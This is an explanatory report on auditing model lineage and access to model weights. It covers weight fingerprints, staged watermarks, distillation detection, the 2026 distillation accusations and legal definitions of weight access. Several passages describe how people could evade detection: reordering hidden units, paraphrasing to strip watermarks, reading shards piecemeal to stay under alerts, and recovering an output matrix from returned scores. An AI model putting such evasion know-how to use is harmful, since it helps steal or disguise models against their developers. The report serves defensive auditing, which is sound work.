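Scores below that gap are harder to interpret. Adding slight random noise to the weights lowered the score for two Gemma models of different sizes from 0.617 to 0.029. Two other same-series scores also fell sharply. Noise that small should hardly affect the size of a matrix. Pairs with a shared base stayed at 0.998 or above.

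The second score, subspace alignment, compares the directions in which matrices produce their strongest outputs:

1. For each matrix, find the 256 strongest output directions in both models.
2. Compute the cosines of the angles between the two sets of directions.
3. Average the three smallest cosines, which belong to the directions that moved most.
4. For each kind of matrix, average the three layers with the lowest scores, then average across the seven kinds.

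| Model | Compared with | Trace | Subspace alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit copy | Qwen2.5-7B | 1.000 | 0.947 |
| Copy with 20% of weights set to zero | Qwen2.5-7B | 1.000 | 0.679 |
| 4-bit copy | Qwen2.5-7B | 1.000 | 0.357 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.998 | 0.823 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B | 0.998 | 0.208 |
| Fine-tune on 5,200 examples | Llama 3.1-8B | 1.000 | 0.976 |
| Fine-tune on 52,000 examples | Llama 3.1-8B | 0.998 | 0.889 |

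More fine-tuning data lowered the alignment, but compression also lowers it, and by more than some training does. The 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-7B is much further from the original than the Instruct model, which went through extensive further training. An auditor therefore can't tell from a low score whether somebody trained a model or only compressed it. For the G matrices, pruning 30% of the weights instead of 10% lowered the score from 0.784 to 0.241.

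The score also does not reliably put the stages of one lineage in order. Tulu 3 trained Llama 3.1-8B in three successive stages, and the resulting models scored 0.783, 0.783 and 0.787 against Llama. The last model was, if anything, slightly closer to the original than the first two.

Chen and colleagues also merged two fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The merge scored 0.978 and 0.972 against its parents and 0.965 against their shared base, similar to the three-way tie in K's family. Both parents scored higher than the base, but one merge is too little evidence for a general rule.

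Both scores are symmetric, so neither shows which model descends from the other. Reordering hidden units to disguise a model should not affect Trace, because it leaves the size of every matrix unchanged. It should disrupt subspace alignment, because the output directions of G and U are defined by the positions of those units.

### Marks added at each stage

A developer that controls how its models spread can mark each one before passing it on. *LineageMark* (Zhang, Xu and Zhu, June 2026) describes a watermark for models that several contributors fine-tune in turn. Each contributor has a private key that selects groups of weights and assigns each selected weight a plus or minus sign. Each group stores one bit. Multiplying each weight in the group by its assigned sign and adding the results gives a positive total for a 1 and a negative total for a 0.

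Suppose a group contains the weights 0.12, −0.05, 0.03 and 0.08, with the signs +, −, − and +. The total is 0.12 + 0.05 − 0.03 + 0.08 = 0.22. This already encodes a 1, but further training could easily push it below zero. The method requires a total of at least 0.5, so it spreads the missing 0.28 over the four weights, moving each by 0.07 in the direction of its sign. The weights become 0.19, −0.12, −0.04 and 0.15, and the total is 0.5. Real groups can be much larger, so each weight can move less. The method also repeats every bit in several matrices and counts larger totals more heavily when it reads the mark.

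Zhang and colleagues tested successive watermarks on OPT models with 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The original developer added a 32-bit mark, then three other contributors each fine-tuned all the weights and added their own. Zhang and colleagues report that all four marks could still be read with high accuracy, and that the marks also withstood quantization and pruning. A contributor can check its mark with only its own key, without the original model. If an unrelated model's bits behave like coin tosses, it would match all 32 by chance about once in 4.3 billion tries.

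In K's family, K would carry one mark, Support two and Airline three, while Code would carry K's mark and its own. A suspect with K's and Support's marks but not Airline's would probably have come from Support. The method is not designed to recover the order of the marks, so this reasoning depends on the developer's record of when it added each one. It also assumes that nobody has erased a mark.

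The largest test model was about one-fiftieth of K's size, and the contributors fine-tuned models but didn't merge them. The key selects weights by position, so reordering the hidden units would scramble the mark unless the auditor first restored the order. The mark also can't identify copies that left the company before the developer added it.

### Choosing one checkpoint from a training run

K's training run produced many checkpoints, any of which could have leaked. The independence test would match a suspect model to all of them. To find the source, the auditor can measure the suspect model's distance to each saved checkpoint and choose the nearest.

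Suppose the developer saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, and the suspect came from step 52,000. Training moved the weights by 1 unit between steps 52,000 and 53,000, and whoever took the earlier checkpoint then changed it by 10 units. The squared distances from the suspect are

- to step 52,000: 10² = 100
- to step 53,000: 10² + 1² − 2 × 10 × 1 × c = 101 − 20c

where c is the cosine similarity between the two changes. If they are unrelated, c is almost zero, and the correct checkpoint is nearer. But if c is above 0.05, the auditor will pick step 53,000 instead.

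Rounding errors are mostly unrelated to the direction of training, so the method should work well for quantized copies. It is less reliable for a model trained further on text like K's, because that training may have pushed the weights partly in the same direction as K's own. In this example, a similarity of 0.05 is enough to give the wrong answer, and an even smaller similarity is enough when the later changes are larger.

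The method requires a reference for every candidate. A thousand full checkpoints of K would take up 140 TB, but the developer could keep just the same million randomly chosen weights from each, which take up 2 MB per checkpoint, or 2 GB in total. In a sample of that size, the cosine similarity between unrelated changes is typically about 0.001, far below the limit of 0.05. The developer should keep the positions of these weights secret so that nobody can alter only them.

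A search for the nearest checkpoint will always return one, even if the true source is not among the references. If the source was step 52,000 and the developer deleted it without keeping a sample, the search would return one of its neighbours, with no sign that the source was missing. A saved content hash would not help, because the auditor can't compute a distance from it.

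## Distillation: copying behaviour without copying weights

Comparing weights can link K to its fine-tunes, merges and pruned copies, but not to its 8-billion-parameter student, which started from new random weights and learned only from K's outputs. To link the student to K, an auditor needs either a behavioural test or a record of who used K's outputs.

### Learning from probabilities or from text

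A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Suppose K's input is "She handed him" and, for simplicity, only three tokens can follow.

| Next token | K's probability | Student's probability |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| the | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| his | 0.2 | 0.2 |

If the developer distills K on its full output probabilities, training adjusts the student to reduce the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p ln(p/q), where p is K's probability for a token and q is the student's. The divergence here is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.4) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.2), or about 0.025, and it would be zero if the two columns agreed.

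If the developer distills K on sampled text, the student trains only on the token K produced. When that is "a", the student's error is −ln 0.4, or 0.92, and training raises its probability for "a". One token doesn't reveal K's second most likely token, but over many samples K produces "a" half the time and "the" 30% of the time, and the student's average error is 1.055. The lowest possible average is 1.030, so the gap is again 0.025. Both methods push the student towards the same probabilities, but text gives a noisier signal and needs more examples.

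Full probabilities are harder to get and store than text. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and 2 bytes per probability, a million tokens of K's output would take up 256 GB, more than K itself. The student also needs the same vocabulary as K, or some way to translate between the two. Text takes up far less space and doesn't require a shared vocabulary, and a customer can buy it from any commercial chatbot. *Leave It to the Experts* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes distillation on text as the most widely adopted kind. It also lists a third kind, which trains the student to reproduce the teacher's internal states and so requires access to the teacher's weights.

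In every case, K's outputs only determine the direction in which training adjusts the student's own weights. Even a 70-billion-parameter student with K's exact architecture would develop its own hidden units in its own order. Zhu and colleagues therefore count a teacher and a student with separate random initializations as independent by definition.

Their exact test behaves accordingly. Every shuffled copy of K gives the same outputs as K, so the student would have learned the same things from any of them. Nothing in the student can therefore depend on the order of K's hidden units, and K is no more likely than its copies to rank as the best match.

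The robust test has no such guarantee, and it did match blocks that had only learned to imitate parts of a Llama 2 fine-tune. But those blocks learned from the inputs and outputs of the blocks they replaced, which someone who has only K's text never sees.

### DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B

This model's name refers to two others. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, started with the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen series and fine-tuned them on text from a teacher, its own much larger reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The *DeepSeek-R1* paper (2025) puts the training set at about 800,000 examples.

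When He and colleagues compared the distilled model with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, their spectral fingerprint gave a score of 0.98, far above the maximum of 0.23 for unrelated pairs. The score reflects the student's origin as a Qwen model, not its distillation, although they list the pair among their tests of "distillation-related modifications". The score should have been the same if DeepSeek had fine-tuned the model on text written by people.

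He and colleagues did not compare the student with R1. If R1's weights have a separate origin from Qwen's, a weight fingerprint should find no connection between R1 and the student, however much R1 influenced the student. The fingerprint also did not identify the student's immediate parent. DeepSeek started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from the same family, but the comparison used the Instruct model.

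Starting weights and teachers can be combined in any way, and a weight test responds only to the starting weights:

| Suspect model | Starting weights | Source of training text | Should a weight test match it to K? |
|---|---|---|---|
| K's 8-billion-parameter student | New random weights | K | No |
| A Qwen model taught by K | Qwen | K | No, it should match Qwen |
| The customer-support fine-tune | K | Human support staff | Yes |
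| A copy of K taught by R1 | K | R1 | Yes |

### Comparing a suspect with several possible teachers

Shi, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models*, try to identify a student's teacher from the student's weights and queries to the possible teachers. They need the weights because they use the student to design the questions. For image classifiers, the method has four steps:

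1. Train a generator to make images that the student classifies with high confidence. The images must also produce internal values with the same averages and spreads as the student's real training images did, which the student stores among its weights.
2. Show these images to the student and to every candidate teacher.
3. For each image, compute the KL divergence between the student's answer and the candidate's, and give the candidate a score of 1 divided by the result. A divergence of 0.05 gives a score of 20, and 0.5 gives a score of 2.
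4. Average each candidate's scores and choose the candidate with the highest average.

In the first of two image-classification tests, the researchers trained four teachers with different architectures on the same data, then distilled each into students of all four architectures. Neither shared training data nor a shared architecture can therefore explain a correct choice of teacher. They repeated this with three distillation methods. They also tested ten public text-to-image models by giving the students and teachers an empty prompt and comparing the pictures.

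| Models | Candidate teachers | Correct with 1 image | Correct with 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 | 4 | 62% | 87% |
| Classifiers trained on ImageNet | 3 | 47% | 75% |
| Text-to-image models | 3 | 89% | 100% |

Random guessing would be right 25% of the time with four candidates and 33% with three. The text-to-image result is partly due to those students' training, which included empty prompts.

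The method always names one of the candidates, even if the real teacher is missing from the list or the suspect had no teacher. An auditor more often wants to know whether one particular model was the teacher. Shi and colleagues tested this yes-or-no question on 30 pairs of text-to-image models, of which ten were real teacher–student pairs. Accuracy was 86% with 50 images and fell to 80% with 100, compared with 67% for answering "no" every time.

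The method also fails when the teacher's influence is weak. Students often learn from correct answers as well as from a teacher, and training minimises

(1 − λ) × (error against the correct answers) + λ × (difference from the teacher)

where λ is between 0 and 1. When λ was below 0.5, a student could be no closer to its teacher than a separately trained model of the student's architecture was. A developer that mixes a modest amount of K's text into a large training set might produce a student of this kind.

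Shi and colleagues leave language models to future work. Step 1 does not apply directly to them, because text consists of separate tokens that a generator can't adjust by small amounts as it can pixels.

### Comparing how models divide up their work

Li and colleagues do test language models. They use the routing in mixture-of-experts models, where a layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. R1 has 256 experts in a layer and uses eight for each token. The researchers measure how often the router chooses each expert for different subjects, such as mathematics or code, and how often it chooses each pair of experts together. They then compare two models by how much of one pattern would have to move to turn it into the other. Because experts are numbered arbitrarily, they use the numbering that makes the two patterns most alike.

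This requires access to both models' routers, and many models, including K, have none. Li and colleagues therefore trained a stand-in. They collected R1's answers to 280 prompts, trained Moonlight, a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, to imitate them, and measured Moonlight's routing.

For the students, the researchers trained a small model, OLMoE, on nine sets of problems in code, mathematics, science and riddles. They trained it on each set twice, once with R1 as the teacher and once without, which gave nine pairs of models. The test was to identify which model in each pair R1 had taught.

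| Method | Correct choices out of 9 |
|---|---|
| Expert routing, with a stand-in for R1 only | 8 |
| Expert routing, with stand-ins for R1 and the students | 9 |
| A classifier trained to recognise R1's writing | 7 |
| Adversarial prompts to reveal the teacher's identity | 0 |

The study's figure for the first result, 94%, is an average across four subject areas, three of which had perfect scores. As a share of pairs, the result is 89%. Nine out of nine is unlikely to be luck, since guessing would achieve it once in 512 tries, but the true accuracy could still be as low as 72%, at 95% confidence. The advantage over the writing classifier is one or two pairs.

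Every pair contained one real student of R1, so the experiment gives no false-match rate. R1 was also the only teacher, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method can tell one teacher from another, which an auditor needs to know. A student of another reasoning model might write similarly and lead to similar routing in its stand-in.

### Watermarks that survive training

A developer that expects distillation can prepare by watermarking the text its model writes. In a common scheme, the software uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to divide the vocabulary at each position into a "green" half and a "red" half, then makes green tokens slightly more likely. Ordinary text is about 50% green. K's watermarked text might be 70% green, and a reader wouldn't notice the difference, but anyone with the key could detect it by counting green tokens.

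A student trained on this text picks up some of the preference. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) call this effect radioactivity. They detected it with p-values below 10⁻⁵ even when only 5% of the student's training text was watermarked.

Suppose a suspect writes 10,000 tokens and 5,200 are green under K's key. Chance would give 5,000 on average, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 50. An excess of at least four standard deviations, as here, would happen by chance about 3 times in 100,000. With 1,000 tokens, the same 52% would be only 1.3 standard deviations above chance, which is weak evidence. The auditor should count a repeated phrase once, because its repetitions are not separate evidence.

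Using a different key for each customer account could also show whose purchases reached the student, but the auditor then has to try every key. With 24,000 accounts, a result with a chance probability of 3 in 100,000 would turn up for about 0.8 accounts on average even if none were involved. Collecting 40,000 tokens solves this, because 52% green tokens would then be eight standard deviations above average, which has a probability below 10⁻¹⁵ of happening by chance.

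The watermark has to be in place before anyone collects the text. It disappears if the collector has another model paraphrase every answer, though this costs money and may lose some of the detail that made K's answers useful.

### Other reasons for similar behaviour

A behavioural match between K and a suspect has at least three innocent explanations.

Both developers may have used the same training data. Li and colleagues note that models trained on similar data, such as the original Llama and Llama 2, overlap in behaviour even without distillation. A model trained on the same data without a teacher is a useful control. Shi and colleagues had such controls, but an auditor rarely knows what another company's training data contained.

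The suspect model may also have learned from chatbot conversations that people posted on the web. This could explain why a model introduces itself as another company's assistant. Its developer would then have trained on the other model's outputs, but without using an account to collect them and perhaps without knowing. An ordinary watermark can't rule this out, because the posted text carries it too. A watermark key unique to one account would help if that account's text never appeared in public.

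Finally, the two models may share a base model, whose training gave them many of the same behaviours. A weight test can detect the shared base. The auditor should then check whether the suspect resembles K more than other descendants of that base do.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Sharing a base model with its teacher also changes what a student can learn. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They kept only the lists that contained nothing but numbers in the required format, then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on them. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. When the student came from a different base model, the effect mostly disappeared.

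The explanation lies in the shared starting weights. Suppose teacher and student both begin at w₀, and the teacher's weights then change by a small amount Δ. For any input, its outputs change by about JΔ, where J is the matrix that describes how outputs respond to each weight near w₀. Now let the student take one small training step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Its weights change by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. To see whether this moves the student towards the teacher, multiply the two changes together:

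Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η|JΔ|²

The result can't be negative, so the student moves towards the teacher, or at worst sideways, whatever the input was about. Cloud and colleagues prove a more general version. The argument fails when the models start from separate random initialisations, because J is then different for each model.

Distillation between relatives can therefore leave a trace in the weights. If an engineer trains a copy of K on the customer-support model's answers, the copy's change from K should point partly in the same direction as the support model's change from K. The auditor could compare the two changes using cosine similarity. A fine-tune on the same human support chats might also move in that direction, so a high similarity would suggest distillation without proving it. The derivation also covers only one small training step, while a real run takes many.

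K's 8-billion-parameter student does not share a starting point with K, so nothing of this kind should appear in its weights. A strange habit found in both models would more likely have come from text that visibly expressed it.

### In-house distillation and outside distillation

As Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) notes, AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper ones. When K's developer does this, the evidence is in its records of training jobs. A typical sequence has two jobs:

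1. A generation job reads K's weight files and writes a file of answers.
2. A training job reads the answers and writes the student's 16 GB checkpoint.

A search for K's digests finds the job that generated the answers but not the job that trained the student on them, because the training job never opened K's files. To find the training job, the auditor has to search again for the digest of the answer file. If the developer distills on full probabilities, one job often loads both K and the student, so a single record connects them.

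An outside company that distills K never touches K's files. The server that runs K reads the weights when it starts up, so the file access log looks the same whether the customers are students asking for homework help or a rival collecting training data. The evidence is in the request log, which records accounts, payment details, network addresses and prompts. The training happens elsewhere, and K's developer can't see the records of it. An employee who collects K's answers through an internal chat service would also show up only in the request log.

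Finding distillation in that log requires looking for patterns across accounts. According to Semafor, OpenAI told Congress in a February 2026 letter that warning signs include users who score the model's responses, try to extract its reasoning or generate large amounts of synthetic data. Anthropic describes variations of one prompt arriving tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. It also says that one reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

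### The accusations of 2026

American companies had suspected Chinese rivals of distillation for some time. According to Just Security, Microsoft's researchers saw people allegedly connected to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's service as early as 2024. On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

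| Company | Exchanges | What linked the accounts to it, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its product plans |

This is evidence about who sent the requests. Anthropic holds the logs and is in a good position to know, but outsiders can't check the summary it published. It also competes with the three companies, and it used the same post to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China.

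The claim that the companies trained on the answers they collected is an inference, though the prompts support it. Anthropic says DeepSeek's accounts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers and to grade responses against a rubric, both of which are useful for training. It also says MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. A company that was only comparing Claude with its own models might switch just as quickly, but would hardly need 13 million exchanges.

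The numbers don't show how much any model gained. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are less than a fifth of the 800,000 examples it used to train the Qwen model, and a small share of a large model's training data. Anthropic later made a larger claim against Alibaba. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports it as 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June.

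The United States government took up the accusation in April. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports the claims of Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser. PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns* reports that the Chinese embassy called them "pure slander". TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation* quotes the embassy saying that Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights."

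On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and CISA (the US government's cybersecurity agency) issued a joint advisory accusing Chinese companies of distilling American models on a large scale. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* lists the six companies named in the advisory: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies allege that these companies obtained billions of tokens through millions of requests to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. They accept that distillation itself is legitimate but object to misusing accounts and trying to get around providers' controls.

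The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* says the advisory lists the models each company targeted and how the company disguised its requests. Like Anthropic's claim, this is mainly evidence of collection. The agencies go further and describe distillation as a central part of the companies' development strategy. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* says they base this conclusion on the scale of the activity. The embassy made its statements in the spring, so it was responding to the White House, not to this advisory.

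OpenAI published its own account on 30 September. Hindustan Times' *Chinese AI giants DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI saw suspicious activity from 1 July and a jump to 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. That is about four requests per user, too few for most accounts to look unusual on their own. OpenAI eventually found a network of more than 15,000 users and linked a core part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot.

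In October, The Information reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on outputs from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models. NDTV's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI'sGPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* identifies the models as DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash 1017 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and says that none of the three companies immediately responded to Reuters. Moonshot had previously denied developing its models through distillation, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*.

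The Astra report makes a direct claim about what particular models were trained on, which request logs alone can't establish. But it relies on anonymous sources with direct knowledge of the matter, and IBTimes UK notes that nobody has independently published server logs, account records or training data to support the claim. Similar answers from Kimi and Astra would not show whether it is true. The most direct evidence would be Moonshot's and DeepSeek's own training-job records and the data files those jobs read.

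## What counts as access to the weights

The developer needs a written rule for what counts as access to K. The rule has to distinguish the contractor who downloaded "summer-test", and now has K's weights in 4-bit form, from a company that distills K, even though neither opened K's listed files.

### Four possible rules

Under the *registered-file rule*, anyone who reads a file on the developer's list of K's files has access to the weights. A program can apply the rule by comparing digests, so two auditors with the same log and the same list will get the same answer.

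The *reconstruction rule* counts anyone who has obtained enough information to rebuild K's weights to within a set tolerance. The reasoning is that a thief wants a working model and doesn't care what format it comes in. The tolerance could be a limit on the relative error,

√(Σ(ŵᵢ − wᵢ)²) / √(Σwᵢ²)

where wᵢ is one of K's weights and ŵᵢ is the rebuilt version. If K's weights follow a bell curve, plain 4-bit rounding in groups of 128 gives an error of about 12%, so a limit of 15% would include the 4-bit copy.

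The *descent rule* counts people as having access to K's weights if they read a model or file made from those weights by copying, compression, further training or merging. Its appeal is that nobody has to choose a tolerance, because a file either descends from K or doesn't.

Under the *capability rule*, anyone who can use a model that does what K does counts as having access to K's weights. Such a model might, for example, score within 5% of K on an agreed set of tests. Developers guard their weights largely because of what people could do with them, and an equally capable student model would be as useful as a stolen copy to someone planning a cyberattack.

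### Eight cases

The cases below assume that one job has divided K among eight GPUs, in shards of 17.5 GB each, and that the developer has registered only K's weight files, including these shards. The optimizer state takes up 12 bytes per parameter, including 4 for the 32-bit master copy, which is 280 GB. The merge is an equal average of K and its code fine-tune, and the memory dump covers all eight GPUs while K is running.

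The adapter is a small file that holds only the changes from fine-tuning. In the common low-rank method, training leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and learns two thin matrices, B and A, so that the fine-tuned model uses W + BA. If W has 8,192 rows and columns, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, the adapter stores 262,144 numbers for that matrix instead of 67 million. An adapter for all the large matrices in K's layers would be about 0.4 GB if K has the same shape as Meta's 70B Llama models.

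| What the person obtained | Registered files | Reconstruction | Descent | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of K's eight shards | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Optimizer state | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4-bit copy | No | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Adapter without K | No | No | Unclear | No |
| Merge of K and its code fine-tune | No | Usually | Yes | Depends on the tests |
| Memory dump from all eight GPUs | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
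| Text from an interface | No | No | No | Yes |
| Distilled student | No | No | No | Depends on the tests |

Anyone who can read the optimizer files has the whole model, because those files include a master copy of the weights, and rounding it to 16 bits gives K's weights. The optimizer state is easy to overlook because its name suggests that it matters only for training.

The memory dump creates a different gap in the log. The server read K's files under its own account when it started, perhaps weeks earlier. Whoever copies the GPUs' memory later doesn't open those files, and the dump has a digest that nobody has seen before.

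It is unclear under the descent rule whether an adapter is "made from K", so the developer has to decide. The adapter's numbers usually start as random values and zeros, not as K's weights, but training them required K at every step. The adapter is useless without K, but someone who has K needs only the adapter to get the fine-tune.

Text reveals very little about individual weights. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, each token carries at most 17 bits of information, while the 4-bit copy contains 280 billion bits. Even if every token carried 17 bits of new information about K, it would take more than 16 billion tokens to match that amount, and ordinary text carries much less.

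An interface that also returns the score of every possible next token reveals more. K produces these scores by multiplying an internal state, a list of perhaps 8,192 numbers, by a matrix E with one row per token. Every list of scores is therefore a combination of E's 8,192 columns. With a little over 8,192 sufficiently varied lists, someone can work out E up to an unknown change of coordinates. E would have about a billion weights, or 1.5% of K. A description of access as "use through an interface" should therefore specify what the interface returns.

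### Where each rule counts too much or too little

In these eight cases, the registered-file rule catches only the single shard, which can't run on its own. It misses the optimizer state, the 4-bit copy and the memory dump, all of which contain a working model. The developer can reduce this problem by registering every new file as a job writes it, but only for jobs on machines it controls.

The rule also counts people who learned nothing about the weights. An engineer who wants to check the names of K's tensors can read just the header of a safetensors file, which is probably less than 100 KB for one of K's files. A simple log would still record that the engineer read the file. A backup service may copy all of K's encrypted files every night without having the key.

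The reconstruction rule works in these cases, but it excludes people who have almost all of K. If each of the eight shards holds ten of K's 80 layers, someone with seven shards has 122.5 GB of weights and lacks only ten layers. Meta removed four of the 32 blocks in Llama 3.1-8B, along with many hidden units, and trained the rest further to make a useful model. A thief might manage something similar with seven-eighths of K.

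Any tolerance will misclassify some files. Setting the smallest half of K's weights to zero gives a relative error of about 27%, so a 15% limit would exclude that copy even if it still worked well. The same limit would include a fine-tune whose weights had moved by 10%, even though the developer may regard it as a separate model. A copy with reordered hidden units would have a very large error unless the auditor matched its units to K's first.

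What a person can rebuild also depends on what they already have. BitX stores the difference between K and a fine-tune. That difference reveals little about K by itself, but someone who also has the fine-tune can recover K exactly. An auditor applying the reconstruction rule must therefore consider everything the person has obtained, including public files.

The descent rule can count so many people as having access to K that "access" means very little. If the developer released the airline fine-tune and 100,000 people downloaded it, all of them would count as having accessed K. So would someone with a merge that was only 1% K. The rule also doesn't count access to the distilled student as access to K.

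The capability rule includes the student if it is good enough, but it also includes every customer who chats with K and everyone who uses an equally good model from an unrelated company. It misses all of K's separate shards. The result can change whenever the developer changes its tests, and an auditor can't read a capability from a log entry, so someone has to run every unfamiliar model.

### Partial reads that add up

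One person can obtain all of K without reading much at once. Suppose employee 4417 reads a different one of the eight shards each week, with a plausible reason every time. No single log entry looks like access to the whole model, but after eight weeks the employee has read all 140 GB.

To notice this, the auditor needs a running total for each person. It should be the share of K's weights that the person has read at least once:

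coverage = |R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ … ∪ Rₙ| / N

Here Rⱼ is the set of weights in the j-th read, N is K's 70 billion weights, and ∪ combines the sets, counting each weight once. Adding up the gigabytes read can overstate access, because someone who reads the same 17.5 GB shard eight times has read 140 GB but has only an eighth of K.

The sets must refer to positions in K's tensors, since files may overlap. Suppose one copy of K is split into eight equal shards and another into four equal shards, in the same order. The first shard of eight and the second shard of four don't overlap, so together they cover 12.5% + 25% = 37.5% of K. The first shard of eight and the first shard of four cover only 25%, because the larger shard contains the smaller one. One can convert byte ranges to positions with the metadata that loading software uses to find each tensor's bytes.

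These totals take little storage. If the developer divides K's 140 GB into 1 MB blocks and uses one bit to mark whether a person has read each block, a complete record takes 17.5 KB per person.

Ordinary work can produce high totals too. If every job gives an engineer one of the eight shards at random, the average number of jobs before the engineer has read them all is

8 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/8) ≈ 22

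After only eight jobs, the expected coverage is 1 − (7/8)⁸, or about 66%. A high total is a reason to check where the data went, but it doesn't prove theft, because an engineer whose jobs ran on the company's servers may never have had a chance to keep any of it.

The total also should not reset after a fixed period. If it covers only the last 30 days, someone can read one shard every five weeks and never exceed 12.5%. It should not start from zero for each new file version either, because someone could take half of K's layers from the 16-bit files and the other half from the 4-bit copy, or combine shards from neighbouring checkpoints, whose weights are nearly the same.

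The log must identify the person behind each job, not just the account. Dozens of engineers may run jobs through a shared account such as "eval-runner", whose total would reach 100% within a day and be useless to the auditor. Even when the log identifies each person, eight people who each read a different shard would have totals of only 12.5%. The auditor can combine the totals of people who work together or send each other files, but the number of possible groups grows too quickly to check them all.

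### What the EU Code of Practice covers

AI companies can voluntarily follow the EU's Code of Practice to comply with parts of the AI Act. AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025), an unofficial online edition, dates the final version to 10 July 2025. The security rules are in the chapter on the most advanced models, which Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces.

Appendix 4.2 of the chapter covers unreleased model parameters. Its stated objective is "accountability over all copies of stored model parameters across all devices and locations", and for this companies must keep a secure internal registry of those devices and locations. They must also control access to the devices, raise an alert when someone copies parameters to an unmanaged device, and encrypt parameters in storage and transit. They may decrypt parameters only for legitimate use, and only into non-persistent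 memory. While the model is running, they should, "as appropriate", use hardware that protects its memory, which would help against the memory dump.

A registry of devices would show that K is on a certain server, but showing that employee 4417 read a third of it there on Monday would require a log of reads.

Appendix 4.3 covers access to the parameters through software interfaces while the model is in use. Companies must authorise only the people and software that need this access, and must review these authorisations at least every six months. They must also limit the number of people whose access is "non-hardened", meaning it lacks protections such as an output rate limit. If output were limited to 1 GB a day, an attacker who controlled K's server and disguised the weights as ordinary answers would need 35 days to steal the 4-bit copy and 140 days to steal the 16-bit original.

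Appendix 4.4 of the Code requires background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, read or write access to unreleased parameters or to the systems that manage such access. This includes an administrator who can grant herself permission to read K, even if her name never appears in the log.

The Code's security provisions don't mention quantized, merged or distilled versions. "All copies" clearly includes K's resharded copy. It should also include the 4-bit copy. According to the chapter, its terms should be interpreted in light of their purpose, which is to reduce serious risks from advanced models, and stealing the 4-bit copy would create nearly the same risks. The argument is weaker for a merge and weakest for the student, which contains no copied parameters. If the student is itself advanced enough, the Code may apply to it as a separate model.

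Another recital, in the Code's transparency chapter, does address fine-tuning. When a company modifies a model and becomes the provider of the new version, its commitments under that chapter should cover only the modification. But the chapter concerns documentation and doesn't specify whether the security registry for K should list the fine-tune.

The Code's security commitment doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. K could therefore lose its protection under the Code because another company published a better model, without any change to K's files. Otherwise the commitment lasts until K's parameters "are made publicly available for download or securely deleted."

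Derived copies make the publication condition hard to apply. The Code doesn't specify whether publishing the 4-bit copy would release the developer from protecting the 16-bit original, or whose publication counts. Under a literal reading, a leak like that of Miqu, Mistral's quantized model, might end the duty to protect the original, which the drafters probably didn't intend.

The Code asks companies to explain how their security compares with relevant standards or guidance, such as the report *Securing AI Model Weights* by RAND, a research institute. RAND's five security levels rank defences by the attackers they should stop, from amateurs to the most capable states. A level can specify how hard K should be to steal, but the developer still has to decide which of K's relatives need the same protection.

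### American definitions

California's SB 53, reproduced as enacted in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a model weight as a number in a frontier model that training adjusts and that affects how the model turns inputs into outputs. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definitions. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the original act on 19 December 2025 and the amended version on 27 March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

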